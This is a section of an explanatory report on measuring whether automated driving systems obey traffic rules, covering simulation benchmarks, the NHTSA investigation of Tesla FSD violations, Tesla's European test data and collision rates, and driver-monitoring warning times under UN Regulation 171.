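nuPlan and NAVSIM v2 penalise crossing a solid centre line more strictly, because the car usually ends up in an oncoming lane, for which they can reduce the score to zero. This penalty applies whatever the marking, so legally overtaking across a broken centre line might lower the score just as much.

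Adding a term for solid lines to the formula would also require data in which those lines are labelled. Smirnova and colleagues point out that simulators built from recordings often lack labels for most signs and road markings. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar gap in NAVSIM, whose maps give the state of traffic elements but not their exact positions.

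Even the traffic-light labels in nuPlan depend on human behaviour. Software labels a light as green if vehicles are moving through the junction in the direction the light controls, and as red if vehicles are slowing or standing in front of the light. A driver who ran a red light could therefore cause the software to label it as green.

### High scores on these benchmarks

The best recent scores exceed those of human drivers. Xiaomi's *DriveZero* reports 95.3 out of 100 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 94.8 for the recorded human drivers and 94.6 for the camera-based system in *Driving on Registers*. Xiaomi's policy also beat the recorded drivers on all six nuPlan tests, averaging 93.6 when it used extra computation to compare possible actions.

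A planner can beat the human score on NAVSIM without complying better with traffic rules. The humans got full marks for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but only 87.5 for progress, because the benchmark measures progress against a rule-based planner that drives further in the same time. Xiaomi shows scenes where the human hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead is clear, while its planner drives on. The first version of NAVSIM would also reward the planner for driving on if the human were waiting at a stop sign.

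On the benchmark's full test set, the version of Xiaomi's planner trained without extra simulated scenes averaged 95.9 for direction of travel and 99.2 for staying in the drivable area. Some of its paths therefore lost points for direction, but the first version of the formula leaves that score out.

On the second version of the benchmark, Xiaomi's own system scored highest in its comparison, at 57.1. Traffic-light scores account for almost none of the differences between systems, because every system scored at least 97.6, including one whose total was only 25.1. Lane keeping separates the systems more clearly. Xiaomi's best camera-based planner scored 95.3 for it in the original scenes but 59.9 after the benchmark shifted or rotated the car. This drop is worrying because a car that fails to return to its lane may drift over a road marking, yet lane keeping has one of the smallest weights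 in the scoring formula.

### TrafficSignBench

Smirnova and colleagues built a benchmark that tests one traffic sign at a time. They started from the Russian traffic code and selected 34 signs that impose a definite duty and appear on Moscow's streets, leaving out warning signs. For each sign they wrote a program that detects violations during a closed-loop run. Some signs only end a restriction or duplicate another sign's effect, so the 34 signs produce 29 types of scenario:

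- Priority (6 types): giving way at junctions, roundabouts and crosswalks.
- Speed (4): obeying maximum and minimum limits.
- Obstacles (8): going around a blocked lane or keeping out of bus and bicycle lanes.
- Routing (11): obeying no-entry signs, turn bans and one-way streets.

The roads come from real maps of Moscow, and software places the signs on them. Each sign type has 100 maps, 20 of them reserved for testing, and each map has ten variants with different traffic and starting speeds. This gives 29,000 scenarios, including 5,800 for testing.

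The researchers arranged a conflict in each scenario because a sign placed at random would often not test compliance. For example, there might be no other car near a give-way sign. At give-way signs, a convoy on the main road sets off just as the tested car approaches. In routing scenarios, the forbidden road is the shorter way to the destination. A run passes only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination, since a car that crashes before the junction has not shown that it would obey.

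Eight of the 17 planners are standard. Five of these are versions of the IDM, two (PPO and CaRL) were trained by reinforcement learning, and one (PlanT-2) was trained by imitation. Another eight are the same planners with added code that forces them to obey the sign, for example by braking hard before a stop line. The last is PlanT-2 after further training on successful runs by the planners with added code.

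The table gives the percentage of runs passed. It leaves out four IDM versions with randomly varied settings, which passed about 9% of runs overall without the added code and 64% to 65% with it.

| Planner | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 14.6 | 26.6 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| PPO | 3.0 | 17.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| CaRL | 2.0 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
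| PlanT-2 | 5.8 | 29.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| PlanT-2 with further training | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.8 | 58.4 | 72.3 |
| IDM with sign rules | 81.2 | 94.8 | 88.3 | 59.7 | 76.9 |
| PPO with sign rules | 77.3 | 94.4 | 86.9 | 64.4 | 77.4 |
| CaRL with sign rules | 80.6 | 95.2 | 87.9 | 68.5 | 80.0 |
| PlanT-2 with sign rules | 82.6 | 98.0 | 79.6 | 38.8 | 67.3 |

Smirnova and colleagues accurately describe the standard planners' results as a near-total failure. But these planners had no explicit access to the rules, so their low scores don't show that they had learned to disregard signs. A planner without the information that a road is closed will take it if it is the shortest route.

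In a further test, the researchers hid the meaning of each sign from the retrained PlanT-2 but left the sign in the scene as an unknown object. Its pass rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4% on 580 matched runs, so the planner had evidently learned to respond to the signs and not just to drive more carefully. What it learned may still apply only to a narrow range of scenarios, because it trained on the same 29 types used in the test, though on different maps.

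Most of its remaining failures were navigation errors. In the full test, it obeyed the sign but failed to reach the destination in 24.7% of runs, and broke the rule in 3.4%. Compliance was lowest for crosswalks and roundabouts, at about 81%. The compliance figures are less certain than the pass rates, because overall compliance was 96.6% in the full test but 90.3% in the 580 matched runs, while the pass rates were almost the same. The study includes no explanation for the difference.

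The researchers see rule-based planners as easy to interpret but hard to extend to new situations, and learned planners as flexible but not explicitly bound by the law. Their results suggest that the kind of planner matters less than whether it has the relevant rule. The IDM is rule-based, but its rules concern the distance to the car ahead, and it failed almost as badly as the learned planners. With the sign rules added, CaRL and PPO did slightly better than the IDM, and PlanT-2 did worse.

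Smirnova and colleagues also conclude that general driving scores can't replace tests of specific rules. Among the standard planners, CaRL had the best driving score and reached its destination most often, but it had the lowest pass rate. Collision rate was the best overall predictor of pass rate, with planners that collided less generally passing more runs, but it was almost unrelated to success in routing scenarios. These comparisons cover only nine planners, five of them versions of the IDM, so the exact correlations mean little.

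Retraining PlanT-2 for compliance also improved its overall performance. The retrained planner had a much higher driving score than the original and collided in 12% of runs instead of 43%, whereas Xiaomi's traffic-light reward lowered every overall score. One likely reason for the difference is that Smirnova and colleagues trained their planner on runs that both obeyed the sign and reached the destination.

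The benchmark has no test for solid lines, because it covers only rules that come from signs. It also gives planners the signs as data, so they cannot misread one. Each scenario mainly tests a single rule, whereas a car in a real exit queue may have to handle a solid line, a closing gap and a lane arrow at once.

### Simulated traffic and real queues

Simulation is a good way to test whether a change to a driving policy affects its compliance with a particular rule, because everything else can stay the same. It provides much weaker evidence of how often the car will break that rule on the road, especially in heavy traffic.

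Vehicles that replay a recording do not react to the tested car, so if it pulls out in front of one, that vehicle keeps going and may hit it from behind. NAVSIM does not count these rear-end collisions as the tested car's fault, and its developers acknowledge that the score gives little weight to what is behind the car. A policy could therefore pull out of a slow queue into the path of faster traffic without losing points for the crash.

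In nuPlan, IDM vehicles follow the centre of their lane and react only by adjusting their speed to whatever is ahead. They do not make room out of courtesy or close a gap to keep someone out, as some drivers did in the Chinese drone footage of forced lane changes. A policy that learns to merge among them may therefore rely too much or too little on other drivers' cooperation.

On the largest nuPlan test set in *DriveZero*, the human drivers' recorded paths scored 93.5 with replayed traffic but 80.3 with IDM traffic. The score fell partly because a recorded path can't respond to vehicles that no longer move as they did in the recording. Xiaomi also trained its policy among copies of itself and found little benefit on nuPlan. The company attributes this to the benchmark's IDM traffic, which doesn't reward more natural interaction. It used the self-play method for its trials on real roads.

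Dense queues are scarce for several reasons. Each scenario in *DriveZero*'s nuPlan tests lasts 15 seconds, but a car travelling at 10 km/h that starts looking for a gap 300 m before a solid line needs 108 seconds to reach the line. In NAVSIM, a car that held its speed and direction originally scored 79%, compared with 91% for humans, so the developers removed scenes where this worked. That made the test harder, but it probably also removed many moments when a car is stopped or creeping in a queue. TrafficSignBench takes its traffic densities from nuPlan, so it has no independent source of heavier traffic.

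The people who drove for nuPlan may also have been unusually good at choosing lanes, because they were professional operators who followed known routes and were told to drive safely. Such drivers seldom realize at the last moment that they are about to miss an exit. Carmakers' tests on real roads avoid artificial traffic, but engineers can't repeat the same traffic queue with a new version of the software.

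Differences between countries' rules are easier to handle for signs than for markings. Smirnova and colleagues looked for equivalents of their 34 signs in other countries and found from 84% of them in France to 100% in Turkey. China, which is outside the Vienna Convention, had 91%. They did not include the United States. Adapting the benchmark would mostly mean changing the signs' appearance, though a planner may still need new training. In the nuPlan study, a policy trained only in Las Vegas scored 0.57 there with replayed traffic and 0.23 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. It also fell to 0.39 in Pittsburgh, so driving on the left explains only part of the drop in Singapore.

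Compliance with solid lines is harder to measure because the law on crossing them varies by place. A simulator would need the type of every line on its maps and the law that applies at each location.

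## Violations recorded on public roads

A violation on public roads usually enters the record only if a driver complains, a crash follows or a test driver steps in, whereas engineers can check every simulator run for violations. Most of the public records concern Tesla's FSD, and they give very different impressions of how often it breaks traffic rules.

### The federal investigation

NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 on 7 October 2025 to assess how often FSD breaks traffic laws and how dangerous the violations are. The investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas. NHTSA's opening report, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, 44 from owners' complaints and the rest from crash reports and the media. Fourteen incidents involved a crash or fire, and ten injured a total of 23 people.

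Carmakers file the crash reports under an order NHTSA issued in 2021. According to the car news site Electrek, they must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash injured someone, killed someone or left a vehicle needing a tow.

| Alleged violation | Complaints | Crash-order reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lights | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or the wrong end of a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
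| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The entries add up to 58 only by coincidence. NHTSA warns that some complaints allege more than one kind of violation, and even with these counted more than once, the complaint counts in the rows add up to only 42, not 44.

In some of the red-light complaints, the car set off before the light turned green or never stopped fully. In others, it showed the wrong colour on its screen, which is a fault but not a violation. In each of the six crash reports, a Tesla using FSD entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of these crashes caused injuries. In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car apparently stopped completely and then drove on while the light was still red. A car that stops has usually responded to something, so these cars probably did not completely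 fail to detect the junction.

The second row includes cars that crossed double yellow lines while driving straight and cars that turned into opposing lanes. None of the rows lists crossings of a solid white line between lanes going the same way. The most similar reports are of cars that drove straight from a turn-only lane, since they also failed to get into the correct lane in time. Owners probably have little reason to report a solid-line crossing that got them to their exit, and it may be legal in some states.

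### Repeated failures in Joppa

Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA consulted the Maryland Transportation Authority and the State Police before opening the investigation, and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. The agency understands that Tesla has since acted to address the problem at that intersection.

A rare random error would be unlikely to produce several reports from one junction. Something about the place, such as the position of the signals or an error in the map, probably led the software to make the same wrong decision repeatedly. A driver who passed through Joppa every day would have faced a much higher risk than the national average.

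NHTSA does not describe the repair. If Tesla corrected a map entry, the repair may have helped only in Joppa. Retraining the driving policy on recordings of similar junctions could have helped elsewhere too. Violations at similar junctions with less traffic may have gone unreported.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla to reconstruct

On 3 December 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which contained eleven requests for data and explanations. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 reports under its crash-reporting order and 4 media reports. Its definition of the alleged defect covers inadequate warnings and traffic violations, including violations at railway crossings. It also covers improper lane use outside intersections, so crossing a solid line could qualify.

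The most detailed request concerns incidents with a confirmed or alleged crash. For each one, NHTSA wants a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and ends with the last violation, the driver switching the system off or the crash, whichever came latest. Tesla must include, with timestamps:

- what the system detected, including signals, signs and lane markings, and whether this was accurate and agreed with the map;
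- the path and lane it planned to take, and what it showed the driver about them;
- when it switched on the indicators, stopped or set off;
- whether it classified the driver as attentive and detected hands on the wheel;
- every alert it gave, and every steering, braking or accelerator input from the driver.

Such a timeline could distinguish causes that look identical from outside the car. Suppose a Tesla drives straight on from a turn-only lane and hits another car. If the log contains the wrong lane arrow, the detection or the map may be at fault. If the arrow is right but the planned path goes straight, the driving policy is the more likely cause. The log could also show that the driver had pressed the accelerator.

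Even a complete log may not show why a car with an end-to-end system broke a traffic rule. A Tesla's log can record how the system read an arrow, but that reading may have had little influence on where the car went, as with the Qualcomm network and traffic lights.

The timeline requirement also leaves out violations that did not end in a crash. NHTSA asked for fewer details about these, including the software and map versions, the location, any video or data logs, and the time between the first alert and the violation. It separately asked Tesla to list every warning FSD gives when it does something that may break a traffic law. That list may be short, because FSD gives no warning for many violations.

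### Tesla's answers and the state of the investigation

A week before its answers were due on 19 January 2026, Tesla asked for more time to find the relevant incidents. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) reports that a keyword search had left 8,313 records for staff to read, at about 300 a day. Tesla said that the search terms also returned many records unrelated to traffic violations.

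NHTSA then granted Tesla more extensions. Tesla expected to finish its list of incidents on 20 February, and NHTSA gave it until 9 March to supply the videos and vehicle data. NHTSA later moved the deadline for material on Tesla's tests and software changes to 13 April and recorded an agreement that this material would cover only FSD (Supervised), although the original request had covered every version, including FSD Beta. On 20 March, NHTSA agreed to a schedule for the crash timelines that ran until 17 April, with written accounts for incidents where the agreed data did not exist.

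By December 2026, NHTSA had apparently neither closed PE25012 nor upgraded it from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, the next stage before a possible recall. Tesla's reconstructions do not appear to be public, and the company can ask NHTSA to keep parts of its answers confidential. Fourteen months without a result is not unusual. NHTSA took 17 months, from October 2024 to March 2026, to upgrade another FSD investigation, into driving in poor visibility. The nine crashes NHTSA counted in that investigation, one of them fatal, are separate from the 58 incidents in PE25012 and mainly concern what the cameras could detect.

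### Later cases

Much can remain unknown about a crash even when Tesla has the data. On 6 July 2025, in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left, killing the Civic's 82-year-old driver. The Tesla's driver and three passengers went to hospital. Local news reports did not mention driver assistance. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a report in which Tesla had told NHTSA that a driver-assistance system was "Verified Engaged".

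Tesla redacted key fields of that report, so the public version does not show whether the driver was using FSD or Autopilot, the company's simpler system for steering within a lane and keeping a distance from the car ahead. FSD is supposed to stop at stop signs, but basic Autopilot is not. If the car was on Autopilot, the software did not fail at this task, although the driver may have expected too much of it. NHTSA listed no deaths when it opened PE25012 three months later, so it had not counted this crash among the FSD violations at that point.

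The records of other fatal crashes have the same gap. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that crossed the median on Route 55 and killed a man. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further cases found in redacted federal records. These records are good evidence that some driver-assistance system was on shortly before the impact, but not that it chose the fatal path, since the driver may have steered or accelerated in the final seconds.

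The evidence is weaker still for a crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026. A Tesla drove past cones and flares into a closed section of motorway and hit a police car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the 22-year-old driver said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed this, and the police had not disclosed the car's model or software version.

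Railway crossings became part of the federal investigation partly because of political pressure. Senator Richard Blumenthal and others urged NHTSA in September 2025 to investigate a growing number of near-collisions there, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). NHTSA's published breakdown doesn't count these incidents separately, so the size of the problem is unclear. Even a few near-misses may justify a closer look, because a collision with a train is likely to kill the people in the car.

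Driverless cars could provide clearer evidence about software, because no supervising driver corrects their mistakes. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected and lists four incidents, none of them a crash. The petition included three links to video footage, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether the allegations justify an investigation. Even if the allegations are true, the finding may not apply to FSD (Supervised), because its drivers can choose how fast it goes.

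### Records for other carmakers

The crash-reporting order also applies to GM and Ford, but its totals aren't a fair way to rank the companies. Electrek calculates that Tesla accounts for roughly 85% of all Level 2 crash reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, but also believes that Teslas cover more miles with driver assistance than any other make. A company with most of the miles would file most of the reports even if its system were no worse than the others.

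The systems also face different rules, because GM's and Ford's highway systems rarely encounter red lights or turn-only lanes. A fair comparison would use the same manoeuvre, such as leaving a congested motorway, and divide each system's violations by its number of attempts. The Chinese makers' city-street systems are closer to FSD, but the American order does not cover crashes in China.

Differences in how companies learn about crashes also distort the totals. A carmaker whose cars send it data automatically can find crashes that another would discover only if a customer called. In a separate inquiry, NHTSA asked Tesla how its employees had discovered the crashes it reported and when they first knew about them.

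### Tesla's fixed-route tests

Unlike the complaints, Tesla's European dossier includes a count of how many times FSD faced each situation. Between June and November 2025, Tesla's safety drivers repeatedly drove six routes, in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. FSD passed 99.03% of the dossier's 233,021 encounters with traffic lights, crosswalks, roundabouts and other features.

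Tesla describes a pass as handling the situation safely and legally, but an encounter counted as a failure if the safety driver stepped in and as a pass otherwise. If FSD crossed a solid line and the driver did not notice or did not think it mattered, the encounter could still count as a pass. A cautious driver could also cause a failure by braking for a red light when FSD was about to stop.

Tesla certified and trained the drivers, who covered the same streets many times. The Barcelona team completed its route 184 times, so it could learn where the car tended to make mistakes. An owner on an unfamiliar road does not have that advantage. Tesla reports no safety-critical events, which reflects well on the safety drivers as well as the software.

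The average also hides large differences between tasks. Intersections and crosswalks make up just over half of the encounters, and FSD passed more than 99% of both. It did worse where it had to obey a particular rule or choose the right lane:

| Encounter | Tests | Failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping out of a bus lane | 1,329 | 95 | 92.9% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 92.9% |
| Motorway exit | 861 | 51 | 94.1% |
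| Digital sign | 935 | 41 | 95.6% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 97.5% |
| Intersection | 73,230 | 572 | 99.2% |
| Crosswalk | 47,474 | 161 | 99.7% |

Tesla's definition does not require a pedestrian to be waiting at a crosswalk or another car to have priority at an intersection, so some passes may have been easy. TrafficSignBench avoided this problem by including a conflict in every scenario. None of Tesla's categories tests whether the car crosses a solid line when changing lanes, and Tesla counted only interventions within its predefined encounters. A driver could therefore have intervened because of an illegal lane change between two junctions without affecting the pass rate.

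### What 99% means per trip

The six teams completed 611 runs, averaging about 37 km and 72 minutes each. Each run had about 381 encounters. There were 2,267 failures in total, just under 1% of encounters. This averages 3.7 failures per run, or one every 10 km or 19 minutes.

There may have been fewer interventions than failures, because one press of the brake could count as a failure at a traffic light, an intersection and a crosswalk. Even if all the failures elsewhere duplicated ones at traffic lights, drivers would have intervened about 1.4 times per run. The actual figure was probably higher, since failures also occurred at motorway exits and bus lanes.

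Tesla chose these routes because they were difficult, and it does not present them as typical driving. On a simpler trip, the car has fewer chances to fail. If it has a 99% chance of passing each encounter and the encounters are independent, the chance of a trip with n encounters and no failures is 0.99ⁿ.

| Encounters on the trip | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 40 | 67% |
| 100 | 37% |
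| 381 | 2% |

A commuter with 40 encounters each way would have at least one failure on about a third of trips. The share could be lower if the encounters were easier than those in Tesla's tests.

However, failures are unlikely to be independent. Tesla's daytime results list the categories six times, apparently once per city. FSD failed 26 of 113 motorway-exit tests (23%) in one set and passed all 507 in the other five combined. The set with the failures also contains 113 motorway entries, which suggests that each run had one entry and one exit. If so, FSD failed at the same exit on almost one daytime run in four. As in Joppa, the average is a poor guide for a driver who uses that exit every day.

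This clustering also makes the results less precise than they appear. Tesla gives a 95% confidence interval of 99.15% to 99.28% for intersections, calculated as if all 73,230 tests were independent. But the six routes contain only about 2,300 separate encounters of all kinds, each repeated about 100 times on average. Repeated tests at one junction are good evidence about that junction but much weaker evidence about other junctions in Europe.

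### Why complaints can't give a violation rate

The rate of complaints is millions of times lower than the rate of failures in the fixed-route tests. Drivers on the test routes recorded a failure every 10 km. Teslas with the newest hardware drove about 2.3 billion miles using FSD in North America during the part of 2024 and 2025 that Tesla's dossier covers. With NHTSA's 62 complaints, that is one complaint per 38 million miles, or about 61 million km. The true distance per complaint is longer, because the complaints also cover cars with older hardware, whose miles are not included.

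The two figures count different events, and the test routes were harder than ordinary roads. But suppose they produced failures 100 times as often. Owners would then have complained to NHTSA about only one comparable error in 60,000. The number of complaints depends on four things:

complaints = miles driven × violations per mile × share noticed × share reported

NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly miles driven with FSD engaged, which would supply the first term. The last two would remain unknown, and both vary with the type of violation. In one complaint on NHTSA's list, reposted online, a parent describes FSD missing a red light and steering towards the potential path of oncoming vehicles. The parent told NHTSA that their daughter was traumatised and developed a high fever that night. Nobody has publicly verified the account. People are much more likely to report an event like this than a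 car crossing a solid white line in a slow queue.

Publicity affects reporting too. Complaints on NHTSA's list rose from 44 to 62 in the eight weeks after it opened the investigation. The increase is more likely to have come from NHTSA finding older complaints, or from news coverage prompting owners to file new ones, than from FSD getting worse. Complaints help identify types of failure, and repeated reports from one place can expose a fault that a national average would hide. They can't establish whether FSD breaks a rule more or less often than human drivers do.

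### A million miles without a collision

Tesla also tested FSD more widely in Europe with its own engineering fleet. It reports 793,000 miles across eight countries in its summary, but 993,940 miles in a more detailed table. Tesla reports no major or minor collisions caused by FSD's performance.

That distance is too short to prove much about collisions. Tesla's data include collision rates for European owners who drive manually with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. At those rates, such owners would have about one collision, major or minor, over the same miles on the same mix of roads, and about a 35% chance of matching the test fleet's record of none.

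A closer comparison in Tesla's own table is with its trained operators, who also drove 1.95 million miles manually in Europe to collect examples of good driving for the network. They had no collisions either, so the European tests can't show whether FSD under a trained supervisor is more or less safe than a trained person driving alone.

### Fleet collision rates

The North American data are much larger, covering nearly 2 billion miles driven with FSD in 2025. Tesla compares them with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features. The table gives the number of major collisions, such as those that set off an airbag, per million miles.

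| Road type | FSD, North America | Manual, North America | Manual, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Arterial roads | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
| Urban collector roads | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
| Local streets | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

Within North America, the rate with FSD was 40% to 69% lower, depending on the road, and minor collisions were 48% to 59% less common. These differences are far too large to be chance, but Tesla acknowledges that they do not establish that FSD caused the reduction. Besides the problems of traffic density and driver choice discussed earlier, the studies do not control for weather or time of day. The FSD group also contains only cars with the newest hardware, and Tesla does not state this restriction for the manual group.

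FSD's advantage is mostly smaller when compared with manual driving in Europe. Its North American crash rate was 43% lower on arterial roads and 16% lower on urban collectors, but there was no measurable difference on motorways or local streets. This comparison may understate FSD's advantage, because manually driven Teslas also crash more often in North America than in Europe. Tesla's larger claimed reductions, of up to 90%, come from comparing FSD with early cars that lack active safety features.

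Even a perfectly controlled study of collisions would not measure compliance, because the number of collisions caused by violations depends on how often the car attempts a violation, how often the driver prevents it, and how often a completed violation ends in a crash. In an invented example, a car starts an illegal manoeuvre once every 100 miles, its driver stops half of them, and one in 50,000 of the rest causes a collision. That produces 0.1 collisions per million miles. If a new version starts twice as many illegal manoeuvres but drivers stop three-quarters of them, the collision rate stays the same.

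On Tesla's fixed routes, drivers recorded a failure every 10 km but no safety-critical events. A low collision rate is good evidence that few people are getting hurt, and regulators should give it a lot of weight for that purpose, but it doesn't show whether the car obeys traffic lights without help.

The gap between traffic violations and recorded collisions is widest for lane markings in slow traffic. Tesla's minor collisions include impacts that nearly triggered the airbags, so a light scrape at 10 km/h would probably not count. A car could cross a solid line in every traffic queue, and occasionally dent another car in the process, with almost no effect on either of Tesla's collision rates.

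## What driver monitoring senses and when it warns

Drivers can correct a car's mistakes only if they are watching the road. The driver monitoring system in a Level 2 car therefore warns an inattentive driver and, if the driver doesn't respond, switches off the automation or stops the car.

### Sensing the hands

The first monitors inferred the driver's state from the car's movement. According to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, Volvo's Driver Alert System, the first such system in a production car, used a forward-facing camera to detect changes in lane position that suggest drowsiness. Many later systems detected steering movements typical of fatigue, often combining this data with journey length and time of day. These methods reveal little in a Level 2 car, because the software keeps the car in its lane whether the driver is awake or asleep.

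The simplest check in a Level 2 car is whether the driver is holding the wheel. A torque sensor in the steering measures the small twisting forces that hands apply, but it can miss hands that rest on the wheel without turning it, which leads to needless warnings. A touch sensor in the rim detects contact electrically and mostly avoids this problem. A driver with one hand on the wheel and a phone in the other passes both checks. Some drivers also deliberately defeat monitoring systems, including those with cameras.

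For years European rules required only a check that the driver's hands were on the wheel. According to Mütze's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2024), the older UN Regulation 79 let a car drive for a minute with nobody holding the wheel before the system had to switch off. At 120 km/h, a car travels two kilometres in that time. Mütze works for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for stricter rules.

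### What the cabin camera measures

A cabin camera adds information about the driver's face. Software finds the face in the image and locates points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It uses these points to estimate the head's yaw (left or right), pitch (up or down) and roll (tilt). If the eyes are clear enough, the position of the pupils gives the direction of gaze. The distance between the eyelids shows whether the eyes are open.

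Everyone blinks, so a driver monitoring system must time how long the driver's eyes stay closed. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, defines a microsleep as a temporary episode that may last up to several seconds, and sleep as unconsciousness from fatigue that lasts longer than a few seconds. If a system waits three seconds to distinguish sleep from a long blink, a car at 120 km/h travels 100 m in that time.

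In *Driver-Net*, Rezaei and Azarmi (2025) argue that head and eye data are not enough to judge whether someone can take over driving. Their research system uses three cameras, each recording 30 frames a second. The front camera captures the head's angles, the side camera captures posture and any object in the hand, and a camera behind the shoulder captures where the hands are relative to the wheel. A neural network combines this information over time and labels the driver "ready" or "not ready". Its labels were correct up to 95.8% of the time on recordings from a driving simulator at the University of Leeds.

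That result concerns takeover requests in Level 3 cars. A driver who is ready to respond to a request can still miss a failure that the car gives no warning of. For Level 2, the study is better evidence that a camera can recognise a driver with a phone than that it can recognise whether a driver is supervising well.

### Turning glances into an attention state

Drivers often look away from the road for good reasons, such as checking a mirror, so the monitoring system needs a rule for when looking away becomes inattention. The simplest rule is a timer that starts when the eyes leave the road and resets when they return. But a driver who repeatedly looks at a phone for three seconds and at the road for one would never trigger a five-second timer, despite looking away three-quarters of the time.

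A running score can catch this pattern. In a made-up example, the score rises by 1 point for every second the driver looks away, falls by half a point for every second they look at the road, and triggers a warning at 5 points. The driver with the phone reaches 3 points after the first glance, drops to 2.5 after looking up, and gets a warning 2.5 seconds into the next glance. A driver who checks a mirror for one second in every four never gets above 1 point.

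A review published by the European Commission identified two gaze-based measures. One flags a driver who looks away from the road for more than two seconds in total within any six-second period. The other is the percentage of a minute in which the driver's gaze stays within 8° of the centre of the road. The second measure can be misleading when the driver is supervising a lane change, because a driver who checks the mirrors and the next lane before the car moves over appears less attentive than one who stares ahead.

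UN Regulation 171 avoids this by basing attention on whether the driver is looking at an area relevant to the driving task at that moment. In the original 2024 text from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), the manufacturer defines those areas, but the dashboard and instrument panel never count. Drivers count as attentive again once they have looked back at a relevant area for as long as the situation requires, with a minimum of 200 milliseconds. Manufacturers must also deal with repeated short glances, but may choose how.

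### The warning times in Regulation 171

The regulation has two main warnings, a *hands-on request* to hold the wheel and an *eyes-on-road request* to look at the road. If the driver keeps looking away, the car gives a third alert to take control at once. After that, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. The table gives the latest permitted time for each step, counted from when the driver lets go or looks away. It also includes the older rule as Mütze describes it.

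| Step | Hands off, Regulation 79 | Hands off, Regulation 171 | Eyes off the road, Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 15 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road | 5 s |
| Stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 30 s | 15 s or 20 s | 8 s |
| Order to take control | – | – | 13 s |
| Last step | System switches off at 60 s | Car begins to stop at 25 s or 30 s | Car begins to stop at 18 s |

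These are upper limits, and a system may warn earlier or skip steps. If the driver never looks up, a car at 120 km/h can travel 600 m in the 18 seconds before it has to begin stopping. Systems approved for hands-free driving under later amendments do not have to issue the hands-on request on motorways.

The first-warning limits apply only above 10 km/h. At or below that speed, as in the exit queue in the earlier examples, the regulation does not require a warning however long the driver looks at a phone. This makes some sense for preventing serious crashes, since slow cars do little damage, but much less for traffic-rule compliance, since a car is most likely to run out of legal chances to change lanes in a slow queue.

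Mütze objects to the five-second limit. A separate EU rule on distraction warnings in ordinary driving allows 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h, plus 1.5 seconds in exceptional situations. The drafters of Regulation 171 simplified this to five seconds in all situations. Mütze would prefer two seconds, citing a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances longer than that at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

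That study predates modern Level 2 systems. A Level 2 car keeps steering when the driver looks away, so the same glance may carry a lower crash risk than in an ordinary car. The argument for a short limit is stronger when the software makes the mistake, because looking away then removes the only check on it. The EU rule is also weaker than it sounds, because it lets drivers look away for six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h and requires systems to detect only long looks towards the lap or feet, not towards the dashboard, where many people mount their phones.

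GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* reports that a second series of amendments to Regulation 171 was adopted. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the amendments strengthen driver monitoring but also extend system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than motorways and to hands-free driving. Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the other changes brought these systems too close to automated driving.

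### Tesla's warnings and Ford's

The cabin camera in a Tesla checks the driver's eyes and whether their hands are free to take over. During hands-free operation, the screen shows a message if the driver's hands are occupied. When the camera can't see the hands and arms clearly, the car uses the torque sensor as a backup and periodically asks the driver to apply a slight force to the wheel.

Tesla's manual describes much the same sequence as the regulation, but gives no times in seconds. A driver who "repeatedly looks away" gets a warning on the screen, followed by stronger ones. If the driver ignores these, FSD switches off for the rest of the drive. If the driver still does not steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop.

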